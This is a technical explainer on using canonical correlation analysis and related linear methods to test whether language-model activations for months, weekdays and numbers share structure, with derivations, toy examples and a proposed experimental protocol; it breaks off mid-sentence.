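# Using canonical correlation to find structure shared between domains in neural network activations

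## What it means for weekdays, months and numbers to share structure in a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates that vector step by step to produce a prediction. The vectors for related words form patterns. For example, the vectors for the months tend to fall in calendar order, and those for numbers have their own order. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method for comparing two such sets of vectors. The analyst first pairs the members of the two sets, say March with 3, and CCA then finds a direction in each set along which the paired members vary together as closely as possible.

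Interpretability researchers, who study how a network reaches its outputs, want to know whether a model has one code for weekdays, months and numbers or a separate code for each. With a common code, a measurement fitted on numbers would also work on months, and an edit that works in one domain would work in the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for a common code. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, works out what month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and then turning 14 into February. This evidence covers only one model and one kind of question, and no published study appears to have run CCA directly between calendar units and numbers.

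### Activations and directions

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The models discussed here are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer (Llama-3.1-8B has 32) adds an output to this vector, computed from the vector itself and from information at earlier positions in the text. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position for one input. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 numbers.

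A model has no single vector for Monday. In the sentence "On Monday, she missed her train", the activation at the word "Monday" differs between layer 2 and layer 28, and it also depends on the rest of the sentence. The token position matters just as much. When Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B calendar questions, they could recover a circle of months or weekdays across the layers at the word that named the starting month or day. At the last token of the question, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer before layers 22 to 25.

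An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector *u* of length 1, and the score of an activation *h* along it is the dot product *u* · *h*, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The score measures how far along the direction the point lies. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be built from a few chosen directions, so two directions at right angles give a plane. Two planes can also lie entirely at right angles to each other, so that moving an activation within one plane doesn't change its score along any direction in the other. This is impossible in three dimensions, but a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for 2,048 planes that are all at right angles to each other.

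### From a domain to a table

A domain is a set of related items, such as the seven weekdays or the numbers 1 to 12. To study a domain, researchers turn it into a table of activations. For *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote 20 sentence templates, put each weekday into every template, and averaged the activations for each day. The resulting table has one row per weekday and one column per activation dimension.

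Gupta and colleagues also measured how much the surrounding text disturbs such a table. They used 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. Measured in radii of the weekday circle, activations for the same day scatter by 0.65, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 apart. Most of that scatter is a shift that the context causes in all seven days alike. When they ended the same excerpt with each day's name in turn and subtracted the mean of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23.

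This is why analysts subtract the mean. Write the activation of item *i* in template *t* as

h(i, t) = a + s(t) + m(i) + e(i, t),

where *a* is a constant, *s(t)* is the shift that the template gives to every item, *m(i)* belongs to the item, and *e* is whatever is left over. If every item appears in the same templates, averaging over templates puts the same constant and the same average shift into every row. Subtracting the mean row then removes both. What remains is how each item differs from the average item, plus some noise. Twelve rows treated in this way span at most eleven dimensions, however many columns the table has.

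A row can be computed from text that doesn't contain the word it stands for. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day falls four days after Monday, and averaged the activations over all questions with the same correct answer. Their row for Friday represents a day the model is about to output, while the row of Gupta and colleagues represents a day it has just read. Both methods are reasonable ways to build a table of the weekdays, but the resulting tables may look different.

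To look at a table with thousands of columns, researchers usually turn to principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most in what is left, and so on. If *X* is the table with its mean removed, PCA splits it into two parts:

X = S Uᵀ.

The columns of *U* are the directions, each a vector with as many entries as an activation. The columns of *S* hold the items' scores along those directions. A PCA plot usually shows two columns of *S*.

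### The weekday and month circles

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2024, reported that weekdays and months lie roughly on circles, in calendar order, in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This finding made calendar units a standard test case.

The researchers used different methods to find the circles in different models. For GPT-2, a small, early model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors. They sorted the dictionary for layer 7 into 1,000 clusters of similar entries, rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results by PCA. The weekdays formed a ring in one cluster, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third. A similar search in Mistral 7B found rings of days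 and months again, with the word "winter" between December and January. For Llama 3 8B they applied PCA directly to activations at the month or weekday in short arithmetic prompts ("Four months from January is"), and at many layers the circle appeared in the first two components.

Engels and colleagues chose the GPT-2 pictures partly by eye. They looked through about 500 of the clusters and plotted the axes on which the circle was clearest. These were usually the second and third, because the first measured a kind of intensity, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone. They also scored every cluster with numerical tests of whether its pattern breaks down into simpler parts, and the three clusters they featured ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. These ranks are good support for the circles, though they would probably be higher if the tests alone had found them.

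Finding a circle in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model computes with it. GPT-2 has the circles but answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly, compared with 125 for Mistral 7B and 143 for Llama 3 8B. Engels and colleagues therefore altered the circles inside the two larger models and checked whether the answers changed.

Later studies have confirmed the circular layout, but researchers disagree about what it means. Gupta and colleagues accept the circle but doubt that it represents a continuous variable. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, later layers changed little near each weekday and sharply in between. Neither the time of day nor uncertainty between two days filled the gaps. They instead describe the weekdays as seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. If they are right, a table with one row per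 weekday leaves out very little.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) groups number lines with historical years, as sequences that form open, rippled curves instead of closed loops like those of months. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise found open curves for ages and letters. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergent Evolution* that language models also represent numbers with periodic features, mainly with periods 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 3 and 13. Months and numbers can therefore share only part of their structure.

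### Three ways for months and numbers to look alike

Comparing two domains requires a pairing, a rule for which item in one corresponds to which item in the other. For months the rule is obvious, with January as 1 and December as 12, but for weekdays it is less clear. Feucht and colleagues began with Monday as 1, but when they moved activations between weekday questions and plain sums, the results fitted only if Monday counted as 5. In another experiment, Saturday as 0 worked best. They do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days, so months are the safer example.

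Suppose a model's activations have only four dimensions, and the months lie evenly around a circle in the first two. January is at (1, 0, 0, 0). March is two 30-degree steps further around the circle, at (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0).

The numbers may lie along the same directions as the months. The number 3 would then also sit at (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), apart from a constant offset between months and numbers, which subtracting each domain's mean removes. With this common code, a direction fitted on months alone would also sort the numbers, and findings about one domain would apply to the other.

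Alternatively, the numbers could have the same arrangement in different directions, with 3 at (0, 0, 0.5, 0.87). The distance between any two numbers would still equal the distance between the corresponding months, so 1 would be as far from 3 as January is from March. But every number would have a value of zero along the month directions. To apply a finding about months to the numbers, someone would first have to fit a map from one plane to the other, and the model itself may not contain one.

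The similarity may also come from the analysis, or from the fact that both domains are ordered lists. Two lists that both increase tend to correlate strongly. The numbers 1 to 12 correlate with their own squares at 0.97, which is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Fitting one set of positions to another also increases their measured similarity. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, predicted the positions of the months from word counts in a sample of Wikipedia, rotated the prediction to fit the measured positions, and got an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the month labels shuffled, the average was still 0.35.

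Common order could also produce shared structure through the text that models learn from. Karkada and colleagues observed that how often two months occur near each other in writing depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that this regularity alone produces the month circle in simple models that learn one fixed vector per word from such co-occurrence counts. By the same reasoning, an open sequence such as historical years gives a rippled curve. At moderate vector sizes, the circle remained when they deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, because many other words also vary with the season. On this account the arrangement is real, but it would appear in almost any ordered list that people write about, so finding it in both months and numbers would be weak evidence that the model connects the two.

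A real model could well mix these cases. For example, it could have one shared direction for early versus late and a separate plane for the yearly cycle.

### Why separate PCA plots cannot settle it

Comparing a PCA plot of the months with a separate PCA plot of the numbers doesn't show whether the two domains use the same directions, because the plots show the scores *S* but not the directions *U*.

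The algebra is short. As Karkada and colleagues point out, PCA coordinates preserve the dot products between items: S Sᵀ = X Xᵀ. These dot products fix all the distances and angles in the layout. Now rotate the entire number table into some other part of activation space by multiplying it by a rotation matrix *Q*. Since Q Qᵀ is the identity matrix,

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = X Q Qᵀ Xᵀ = X Xᵀ,

and nothing in the layout has changed. PCA gives the same picture as before, apart from arbitrary flips, or turns where two components are equally strong. The four-dimensional months and numbers above would yield the same ring of twelve points whether they shared a plane or not.

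Engels and colleagues built a case of this kind while testing their search method. They generated artificial activations in ten dimensions, half on a circle in one plane and half on a circle in a second plane at right angles to the first. Their method separated the two circles correctly. In separate plots, both with axes labelled "PCA axis 1" and "PCA axis 2", the circles look the same even though their planes share no direction.

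Plots can also hide shared structure. PCA ranks directions by how much the items vary along them, so a shared direction with little variance may be the sixth component in one domain and the second in the other, where people are unlikely to compare them. The ranking also depends on the prompts. Gupta and colleagues used sentences that gave both a clock time and a weekday, and found that the first component mostly tracked the hour, while the weekday ring appeared only in the second and third.

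Running PCA on both tables stacked together puts months and numbers on common axes. But it still ranks directions by variance, and it doesn't use the pairing between rows, such as March with 3.

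## How canonical correlation analysis compares two sets of activations

CCA uses the pairing and searches both tables together. The statistician Harold Hotelling published the method in 1936 as a general way to relate two sets of measurements. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought it to deep learning, using it to compare layers of image classifiers.

### The calculation step by step

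Let *X* be the table of months, with 12 rows and *p* columns, and *Y* the table of numbers, with 12 rows and *q* columns. Row 3 holds March in *X* and the number 3 in *Y*. The columns are usually the first few PCA scores of each domain rather than all 4,096 activation dimensions, because CCA doesn't give meaningful results when there are more columns than items.

The first step is to subtract each column's mean. For any direction *w* in the month table and *v* in the number table, the scores *Xw* and *Yv* are then two lists of twelve values. CCA chooses *w* and *v* to make the correlation between these lists as large as possible:

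ρ = wᵀCv / √(wᵀAw · vᵀBv).

A = XᵀX/12 is the covariance matrix of the months, which shows how the columns of *X* vary together, and B = YᵀY/12 is the covariance matrix of the numbers. The cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY/12 shows how each column of *X* varies with each column of *Y*.

The second step, whitening, removes the denominator. It transforms each table so that its columns are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. PCA scores are already uncorrelated, so whitening them only requires dividing each column by its standard deviation. The whitened data has equal variance in every direction, so a direction that once held 1% of the variance counts as much as one that held 60%. If the tables aren't in PCA coordinates, multiplying *X* by A^(−1/2) and *Y* by B^(−1/2) whitens them.

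What remains is the cross-covariance of the two whitened tables,

K = A^(−1/2) C B^(−1/2).

The third step is a singular value decomposition, which factors any matrix *K* as K = L D Mᵀ. Within *L* and within *M*, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. *D* has non-negative values on its diagonal, in descending order. These values are the canonical correlations, and each lies between 0 and 1 (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*).

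The last step converts the columns of *L* and *M* back into directions for the original tables. If *l* and *m* are the first columns of *L* and *M*, the first pair of directions is w = A^(−1/2) l and v = B^(−1/2) m, and the item scores are *Xw* and *Yv*. These directions and scores make up the first canonical component. Each later pair of columns gives another component, whose scores are uncorrelated with those of the earlier ones. There are as many components as there are columns in the smaller table. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since flipping the sign of both lists of scores doesn't change their correlation.

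Projecting activations onto *w* gives the scores, but activations don't generally move along *w* as the score rises. They move along *Aw*, whose entries are the covariances of each column with the scores. The two directions coincide after whitening but can differ considerably in the original coordinates, so anyone who wants to edit a model's activations along a canonical component has to choose between them.

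### Why a linear change to either table makes no difference

Suppose someone multiplies the month table by an invertible matrix *T*, which may rotate it, stretch it or shear it. Every list of scores that was available before is still available, because the direction T⁻¹w gives

(XT)(T⁻¹w) = Xw.

No new lists become available either, so CCA chooses from the same candidates and returns the same correlations and item scores. Only the directions change. The number table can undergo a different linear change at the same time without affecting the correlations or scores.

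Morcos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy recurrent network, which updated its state vector at each step of a sequence only by rotating it. By cosine or Euclidean distance, the states at different steps looked largely unrelated to the final state, but by CCA they were all equivalent to it.

This property makes CCA suitable for detecting when months and numbers have the same arrangement in different places. In the earlier four-dimensional example, CCA gives two correlations of exactly 1 whether the numbers share the months' plane or occupy the other one. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the directions afterwards. The correlations would also be 1 if the numbers lay on a long thin ellipse, since stretching a circle is a linear change.

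Because CCA ignores linear changes, it is also a weaker test of the pairing. Rotating a circle by 90 degrees is a linear change, so if both domains are circles, pairing January with 4, February with 5 and so on to December with 3 also gives correlations of 1. So does pairing the months with the numbers in reverse. CCA therefore couldn't show which month comes first in the model's ordering, and on two circles with one point per weekday it would have missed the unusual numbering that Feucht and colleagues found.

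### Why the tables must have few columns

With only twelve items, CCA always matches the two tables perfectly if their dimensions aren't reduced first. A centred list of twelve scores has eleven dimensions, so if the month and number tables each have eleven independent columns, weighted sums of either table's columns can produce every such list. CCA then finds eleven correlations of 1, whatever the activations contain.

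Even after moderate reduction, CCA can find perfect correlations between unrelated tables. If the analyst keeps six columns for each domain, the month scores and the number scores each fill a six-dimensional subspace of the eleven dimensions. Two such subspaces must share at least one line, so both tables can produce the same list of scores. In general, *p* and *q* columns guarantee at least p + q − 11 perfect correlations for twelve items. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) compared a model's vectors for the same words in different contexts, keeping ten components per table before running CCA. With twelve months, that setting would guarantee nine perfect correlations. The seven weekdays leave only six dimensions, so four columns in one table and three in the other are enough to guarantee a perfect correlation. Below these limits, unrelated tables can still correlate strongly by chance,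 which a permutation test can measure by repeating the analysis with the pairing shuffled.

Raghu and colleagues built dimensionality reduction into their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first applies a singular value decomposition, which amounts to PCA, to each set of activations separately and keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those directions. They reasoned that many low-variance directions in a trained network are mostly noise, and that CCA alone treats them the same as any other direction.

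They also checked that the directions SVCCA finds matter for the network's accuracy. They trained two image classifiers from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, and applied SVCCA to corresponding layers. In a layer of 512 neurons, projecting the outputs onto the first 25 SVCCA directions gave almost the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Matching that accuracy with individual neurons took far more than 25, whether they were chosen at random or for being the most active. The two networks shared a task and inputs, so the result needs a separate test before it is applied to two domains inside one language model.

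The 99% rule also depends on having many rows. Raghu and colleagues had thousands of images. With only twelve monthly averages, reaching 99% could take most of the eleven available dimensions, and CCA would again give perfect scores. For small domains, fixing a low number of components in advance is safer.

Reducing each table with PCA before applying CCA can discard a shared direction that has low variance. It also makes the comparison less invariant to linear changes, because stretching a table alters which directions hold the most variance. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this with batch normalization, which only shifts and rescales a layer's outputs. Plain CCA should treat the layers before and after it as identical, but SVCCA gave them a slightly lower similarity because the rescaling had changed which directions made up the 99% of variance that PCA kept.

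Regularized CCA is the main alternative to dropping directions. It replaces *A* with *A* + λ*I* and *B* with *B* + λ*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. The added term reduces the contribution of low-variance directions without removing them. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary CCA. As λ grows, the method increasingly favours directions with large covariance over those with high correlation, and the invariance weakens. Analysts can choose λ by testing which value best predicts items left out of the fit.

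### Turning several correlations into one figure

CCA returns a series of correlations, but papers often report a single similarity score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the mean canonical correlation and the mean squared canonical correlation as the standard choices. SVCCA uses the mean canonical correlation, computed over the directions kept after its first step.

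A plain mean of the canonical correlations treats all components as equally important and discards information about the tables' size. Raghu and colleagues give an example with three tables. The first has 50 dimensions. The second has 200, of which 50 match the first and 150 are noise. The third also has 200, of which 50 match the first and 150 carry other useful information. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 between the first table and either of the larger ones, even though the matching dimensions hold nearly everything of value in the second table and only part of what is valuable in the third.

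Morcos and colleagues proposed to weight each correlation by how much of the original table its component accounts for. Let *h*ᵢ be the list of item scores for component *i*, scaled to length 1, and let *z*ⱼ be column *j* of one of the original tables. Projection-weighted CCA computes

αᵢ ∝ Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,  with the αᵢ adding up to 1,

and reports Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ. The angle brackets stand for the dot product. A component whose scores resemble many large columns gets a large weight, and one that resembles only small columns gets a small weight.

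To test this, they built pairs of artificial tables, each with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. The two tables shared a signal in 20 to 199 dimensions, rotated at random in the second table, and held unrelated noise in the rest. The plain mean fell steeply as the share of noise rose, even though the full signal was still present. SVCCA did better, and the projection-weighted mean stayed largely steady. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) likewise describes the weighting as a way to make CCA less sensitive to perturbation.

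The weights come from only one of the tables, so comparing months with numbers can give a different figure from comparing numbers with months. The weights also depend on the scale of the columns, so a linear transformation of the columns can change the weighted figure even though it doesn't change the correlations.

### Generalized CCA for three or more domains

Someone who also has tables for clock hours and the first twelve letters could run CCA on every pair, but the components from different pairs need not agree. Generalized CCA looks for one set of scores that all the tables can reproduce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used a version that goes back to work by Horst (1961) and Kettenring (1971). Written for domains *d*, it is

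minimize Σ_d ‖G − X_d W_d‖²  subject to GᵀG = I.

*G* holds the common scores, with one row per item and *r* columns. The matrix *W*_d turns the activations of domain *d* into an approximation of those scores, and the double bars mean the sum of all squared errors. The constraint makes the columns of *G* uncorrelated and of length 1, which rules out the otherwise perfect solution of setting everything to zero.

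For a given *G*, the best *W*_d is an ordinary least-squares fit, and substituting it leaves only *G* to find. Let *P*_d be the matrix that projects any list of scores onto the lists that table *d* can produce. The columns of *G* are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the sum of all the *P*_d, meaning the lists that this sum scales up the most without changing their direction. With four domains, a list of scores has an eigenvalue of 4 if all four tables can produce it exactly. With two domains, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + ρ, where ρ is the first canonical correlation, so the method reduces to ordinary CCA.

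The total can be high even when a component fits some domains much better than others. For example, a component could fit months and hours perfectly, since both are cyclic, but fit letters badly, so it is worth reporting how well each column of *G* correlates with each domain's own approximation. The items must also match one-to-one across all the tables, so seven weekdays can't be combined with twelve months.

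Xu and colleagues applied generalized CCA to layers rather than domains. They gave models such as Llama-3.1 70B a description, for example "Earth's natural satellite", and took the activation from which the model predicts the matching word. They made a table for each middle and late layer, with one row per concept. They then found a subspace in which the layers' activations matched almost perfectly, using a permutation test to choose its number of dimensions. The rows could be paired across layers because each row held the same concept in the same prompt, whereas rows from different domains, such as months, numbers and letters, are not guaranteed to correspond.

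### Where the pairs come from

The safest pairs come from observing the same input twice, because there is then no need to argue that the two rows belong together. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, stored the outputs of about 1,700 vision models for the same images, with an identifier that links each image across models, and tested CCA as one way to translate between models. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* paired each word with itself in another context.

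Pairing months with numbers needs justification. March is the third month of the calendar, but it is only a hypothesis that the model also matches March with 3. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) had to choose such a pairing to compare the distances within one domain with those within another. Trying every pairing would have taken too much computation, since even twelve items allow 479,001,600 of them. The study instead fixed the pairing expected of a model with a sound understanding of the world, and checked that random pairings did worse. Choosing the pairing beforehand is also sensible because a search for the highest correlation among so many pairings would be sure to find some high ones by chance.

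Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, compared domains without matching their items. They used six sets of 120 images: animals, vehicles, fruits, vegetables, furniture and a mixed set. People had rated how similar the images within each set were. For each set, the researchers trained a linear projection that reduced the 4,096 outputs of the image classifier VGG-19 to 64 dimensions, so that the dot product of two projected images predicted the human rating. They then passed the images from all six sets through each projection, which gave one table per projection with a row for every image. A chair image, for example, had a row in both the fruit table and the vegetable table, so regularized CCA could compare the two tables.

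Fruits and vegetables had the most in common, as one would expect, followed by animals and vehicles. Jha and colleagues suspected that the less obvious similarity between animals and vehicles came from shared backgrounds such as grass, sky and water. The fruit and vegetable result should also be treated with caution, because the projections for those domains explained only about 30% of the variance in the human ratings they were trained to capture, compared with 64% for animals.

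In this design, the correlation relates what two projections extract from the same inputs, without pairing particular fruits with particular vegetables. A language-model version could train one projection to recover the position of months and another to recover the value of numbers, pass the same activations through both, and run CCA on the outputs. That would avoid assuming that March goes with 3. But a high correlation could mean either that the projections use the same directions or that they use different directions that happen to vary together in the chosen texts, as sky and grass may have done in the images.

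### A circle and a line

In a made-up example, the months are evenly spaced on a circle, with month *i* at (cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12), and the numbers 1 to 12 are on a straight line, with number *i* at *i*. Each month is paired with its number, from January with 1 to December with 12. The two shapes have little in common except that the items are in order on both.

The month columns already have a mean of zero. Each has a variance of 1/2 and they are uncorrelated, so whitening multiplies them by √2. The numbers have a mean of 6.5 and a variance of 143/12, or about 11.92, so whitening divides them by 3.45. The cross-covariance has two entries, 0.5 for the cosine and −1.87 for the sine. After whitening these become 0.205 and −0.764. *K* is a single column here, and its one singular value is its length:

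ρ = √(0.205² + 0.764²) ≈ 0.79.

The calculation works for a cycle of any length *N*. The sum of *i* times the cosine is N/2, and the sum of *i* times the sine is −(N/2) cot(π/N). Their squares add up to N²/(4 sin²(π/N)). Dividing by the month columns' sum of squares, N/2, and by that of the centred numbers, N(N²−1)/12, gives

ρ² = 6 / ((N²−1) sin²(π/N)).

For *N* = 12 this is 0.626, and its square root is 0.791. The square root would be 0.81 for the seven days of the week and 0.78 for twenty-four hours, which is also the limit for very long cycles.

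The item scores appear to agree less than a correlation of 0.79 would suggest. The best month direction gives month *i* the score −sin(2π(i−0.5)/12). The table shows both lists of scores, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| Month | Number | Month score | Number score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −0.37 | −1.59 |
| February | 2 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| March | 3 | −1.37 | −1.01 |
| April | 4 | −1.37 | −0.72 |
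| May | 5 | −1.00 | −0.43 |
| June | 6 | −0.37 | −0.14 |
| July | 7 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| August | 8 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| September | 9 | 1.37 | 0.72 |
| October | 10 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| November | 11 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| December | 12 | 0.37 | 1.59 |

The number scores rise steadily, but the month scores fall to a low in March and April, rise to a high in September and October, and then fall again. January has the same score as June, and December the same as July. Most of the correlation comes from the split between the first and second halves of the year. A feature that recorded only which half a month falls in would correlate with the numbers at 0.87, more than the circle does.

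The choice of first month doesn't affect the correlation either. If we pair April with 1, May with 2, and so on up to March with 12, the correlation is again exactly 0.79, because this only rotates the circle of months. June and July, now paired with 3 and 4, have the lowest scores. So the correlation of 0.79 is not evidence that the months begin with January.

We can expose the mismatch by fitting the line to eleven of the pairs, predicting the number for the missing month, and repeating this for each month. The correlation between predicted and true numbers drops to 0.61. The prediction for January, which should be 1, is 7, and the prediction for December is 6. With two real circles, the predictions would be exact, because eleven pairs are more than enough to determine the map between them.

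The correlation rises sharply if the number line is slightly curved, as number lines in language models tend to be. Suppose the numbers have a second column, (i − 6.5)², which bends the line into an arc. CCA now finds two components, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.79. Among the months, the new component's scores are highest for December and January and lowest for June and July. Among the numbers, they are highest for 12 and 1 and lowest for 6 and 7. For the numbers, this component only measures distance from the middle of the list, so it is not a shared yearly cycle.

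However small the bend is, whitening enlarges it to the same spread as the line. If the bend has a tenth of the line's spread, projection weighting from the number table gives an overall figure of 0.81, close to the correlation for the line alone. Weighting from the month table, where both directions are equally strong, gives 0.88, the same as the plain mean. A plot of the twelve scores immediately shows that one domain is a closed ring and the other an open curve, but none of these summaries do.

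### A protocol for months against numbers

The closest published studies did not run CCA between calendar units and numbers, though such an experiment would not be hard to design. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses the most similar method. It applies SVCCA to the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks, such as counting apples and naming the next number, and pairs each number with itself across tasks. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) is closest in subject because it compares months with digits, in a small model. It measures the angle between the directions that best predict each domain's order, without pairing items.

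A comparison of months and numbers would begin with prompts that suit both domains. If months appear in sentences about holidays and numbers in sums, the context will differ along with the item. Sentences such as "She wrote down March" and "She wrote down 3" avoid this, and they also keep "March" and "May" from being read as verbs. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a good example of how to vary the prompts. They changed the names, nouns and dates in a scheduling sentence, allowed only choices that kept the number of tokens the same, and averaged over ten versions. Digits and number words need separate tables, because Hu and colleagues found the two formats in distinct regions of activation space. If a tokenizer splits a month's name, the analyst must decide whether to average the pieces, as Singh did, or use the last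 one.

The analysis also requires choosing which token's activations to use. At the last token of a calendar question, the activation mixes the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Engels and colleagues had a related problem with their arithmetic prompts, where much of the straight-line structure in the plots came from the number to be added. The remedy is to ask every combination and average over whatever isn't of interest, as Arora and colleagues did for questions that contain three months. They split each activation exactly into a mean, a part for each month alone, a part for each pair and a part for all three together. The part for one month, averaged over all choices of the other two, gives a row for a month table without the other months' effects mixed in.

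The choice of layer needs similar care, because the circles don't appear at every layer. For the last token in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 is the obvious starting point. Feucht and colleagues found a mechanism there that appeared to serve months, weekdays and hours alike. Arora and colleagues, with quite different questions, found that the three-month part of the activation becomes organized by the answer at the same layer. Testing all 32 layers is also reasonable, but the best of the 32 results will overstate the correlation. To avoid this, the analyst could choose the layer on one half of the prompts and report the correlation on the other.

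Two to four PCA components per domain seem sensible for twelve items, with results reported for each number of components. The pairing of items, such as January with 1, should be fixed before anyone looks at the data. Shifted and reversed pairings are also worth reporting, since they take almost no extra work and show whether the result depends on where the year begins.

To test whether the correspondence between months and numbers extends to new items, the analyst leaves out a month together with its number, repeats the PCA and the CCA on the other eleven pairs, and then scores the missing pair. Components can change sign or order from one fit to the next, so the analyst has to line them up before collecting the held-out scores. Fitting on some sentences and testing on others is a weaker test. It shows that the scores are stable, but not that the match extends to new items, because all twelve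 months have already appeared in the fit. Entering 20 sentences per month as 240 separate rows has the same weakness, because the table still contains only twelve pairs.

The report should then plot the scores for every component, with the months' and numbers' scores side by side in calendar order. Two steady rises would suggest a shared order from early to late. Two waves with the same period would suggest a shared cycle, but only if the numbers continue the wave beyond 12 and don't just bend at the ends. Each plot should also give the share of each domain's variance that the component accounts for, because a pattern can be perfectly organized and still account for almost none of the variance. Arora and colleagues reported a similar figure for their components.

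## Other linear methods and what each counts as a match

CCA treats a circle and a long thin ellipse as the same shape, and gives the same scores whether two domains share a plane or lie in separate ones. Other linear methods detect one or both of these differences. Each method ignores certain changes to the activation tables, such as a rotation, and counts two domains as a match if they differ only by those changes.

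The earlier four-dimensional example shows the differences. The months lie on a circle of radius 1 in one plane, and the numbers lie on an identical circle in an orthogonal plane. Both canonical correlations are 1.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) looks for a large covariance instead of a large correlation. It chooses directions *w* and *v*, each of length 1, to maximize

wᵀCv = ρ · sd(Xw) · sd(Yv),

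where *C* and ρ are the cross-covariance matrix and the correlation, as in CCA, and sd is the standard deviation of each list of scores. The solution is the singular value decomposition of *C* itself, without the whitening that CCA applies first.

PLS therefore favours directions along which the items vary a lot. A pair of directions with a perfect correlation but standard deviations of 0.1 has a covariance of 0.01. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 has a covariance of 0.5, so PLS ranks it far higher. Rotating either table doesn't change the covariances, but stretching one does.

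On the two circles, PLS finds two pairs of directions with a covariance of 0.5 each. This is the highest possible value, because the items have a variance of 0.5 along every direction in their own plane. The match is perfect under both PLS and CCA here.

PLS doesn't invert a covariance matrix, so it can handle twelve rows and 4,096 columns, where CCA gives meaningless perfect scores. Regularized CCA becomes PLS as λ gets very large. With 4,096 columns, PLS will still find some covariance by chance, so it needs a permutation test as much as CCA does.

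### Procrustes alignment

Procrustes alignment tries to lay one set of points on top of the other without changing its shape. After subtracting each table's mean, it solves

minimize ‖sXQ − Y‖²,

where *s* is a single scale factor and *Q* is a rotation, which may include a reflection. The best *Q* comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A convenient score is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖ ‖Y‖, which is 1 for a perfect fit. Procrustes alignment ignores where a shape lies, which way it faces and how large it is. It counts two domains as the same only if all the distances between items are in the same proportions.

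A quarter turn from the first plane into the second lays the months exactly on the numbers, so the score is 1.

DuPre and Poline (2019), in *An overview of functional alignment in artificial and biological neural networks*, point out that estimating the rotation properly requires at least as many samples as columns. Twelve months determine the rotation only within the eleven or fewer dimensions they span. Outside those dimensions, any rotation fits equally well, so *Q* gives no information about where other activations, such as those for weekdays, should go.

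### Comparing the distances between items

Another approach is to leave the two tables where they are and compare the relations among the items within each. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, measures the distance between every two months and between every two numbers. Twelve items give 66 distances per domain. RSA then correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(d(X), d(Y)).

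The analyst can choose other measures for either step. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, the original version used correlations between items in the first step and a rank correlation in the second.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses dot products instead of distances. In its usual linear form, it is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where both tables have their means removed. The numerator compares columns, but it equals the dot product of the two item-by-item matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is therefore the cosine between two lists of item similarities. It is high when months with a large dot product correspond to numbers with a large dot product.

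Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging either table doesn't affect linear CKA or the distance version of RSA. Both give the two circles a score of 1, because all 66 distances match.

### Whether the directions coincide

None of these scores depends on whether the domains occupy the same part of activation space. Principal angles measure this directly. Let the columns of *U* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the months' subspace, and let the columns of *V* do the same for the numbers. The singular values of

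UᵀV

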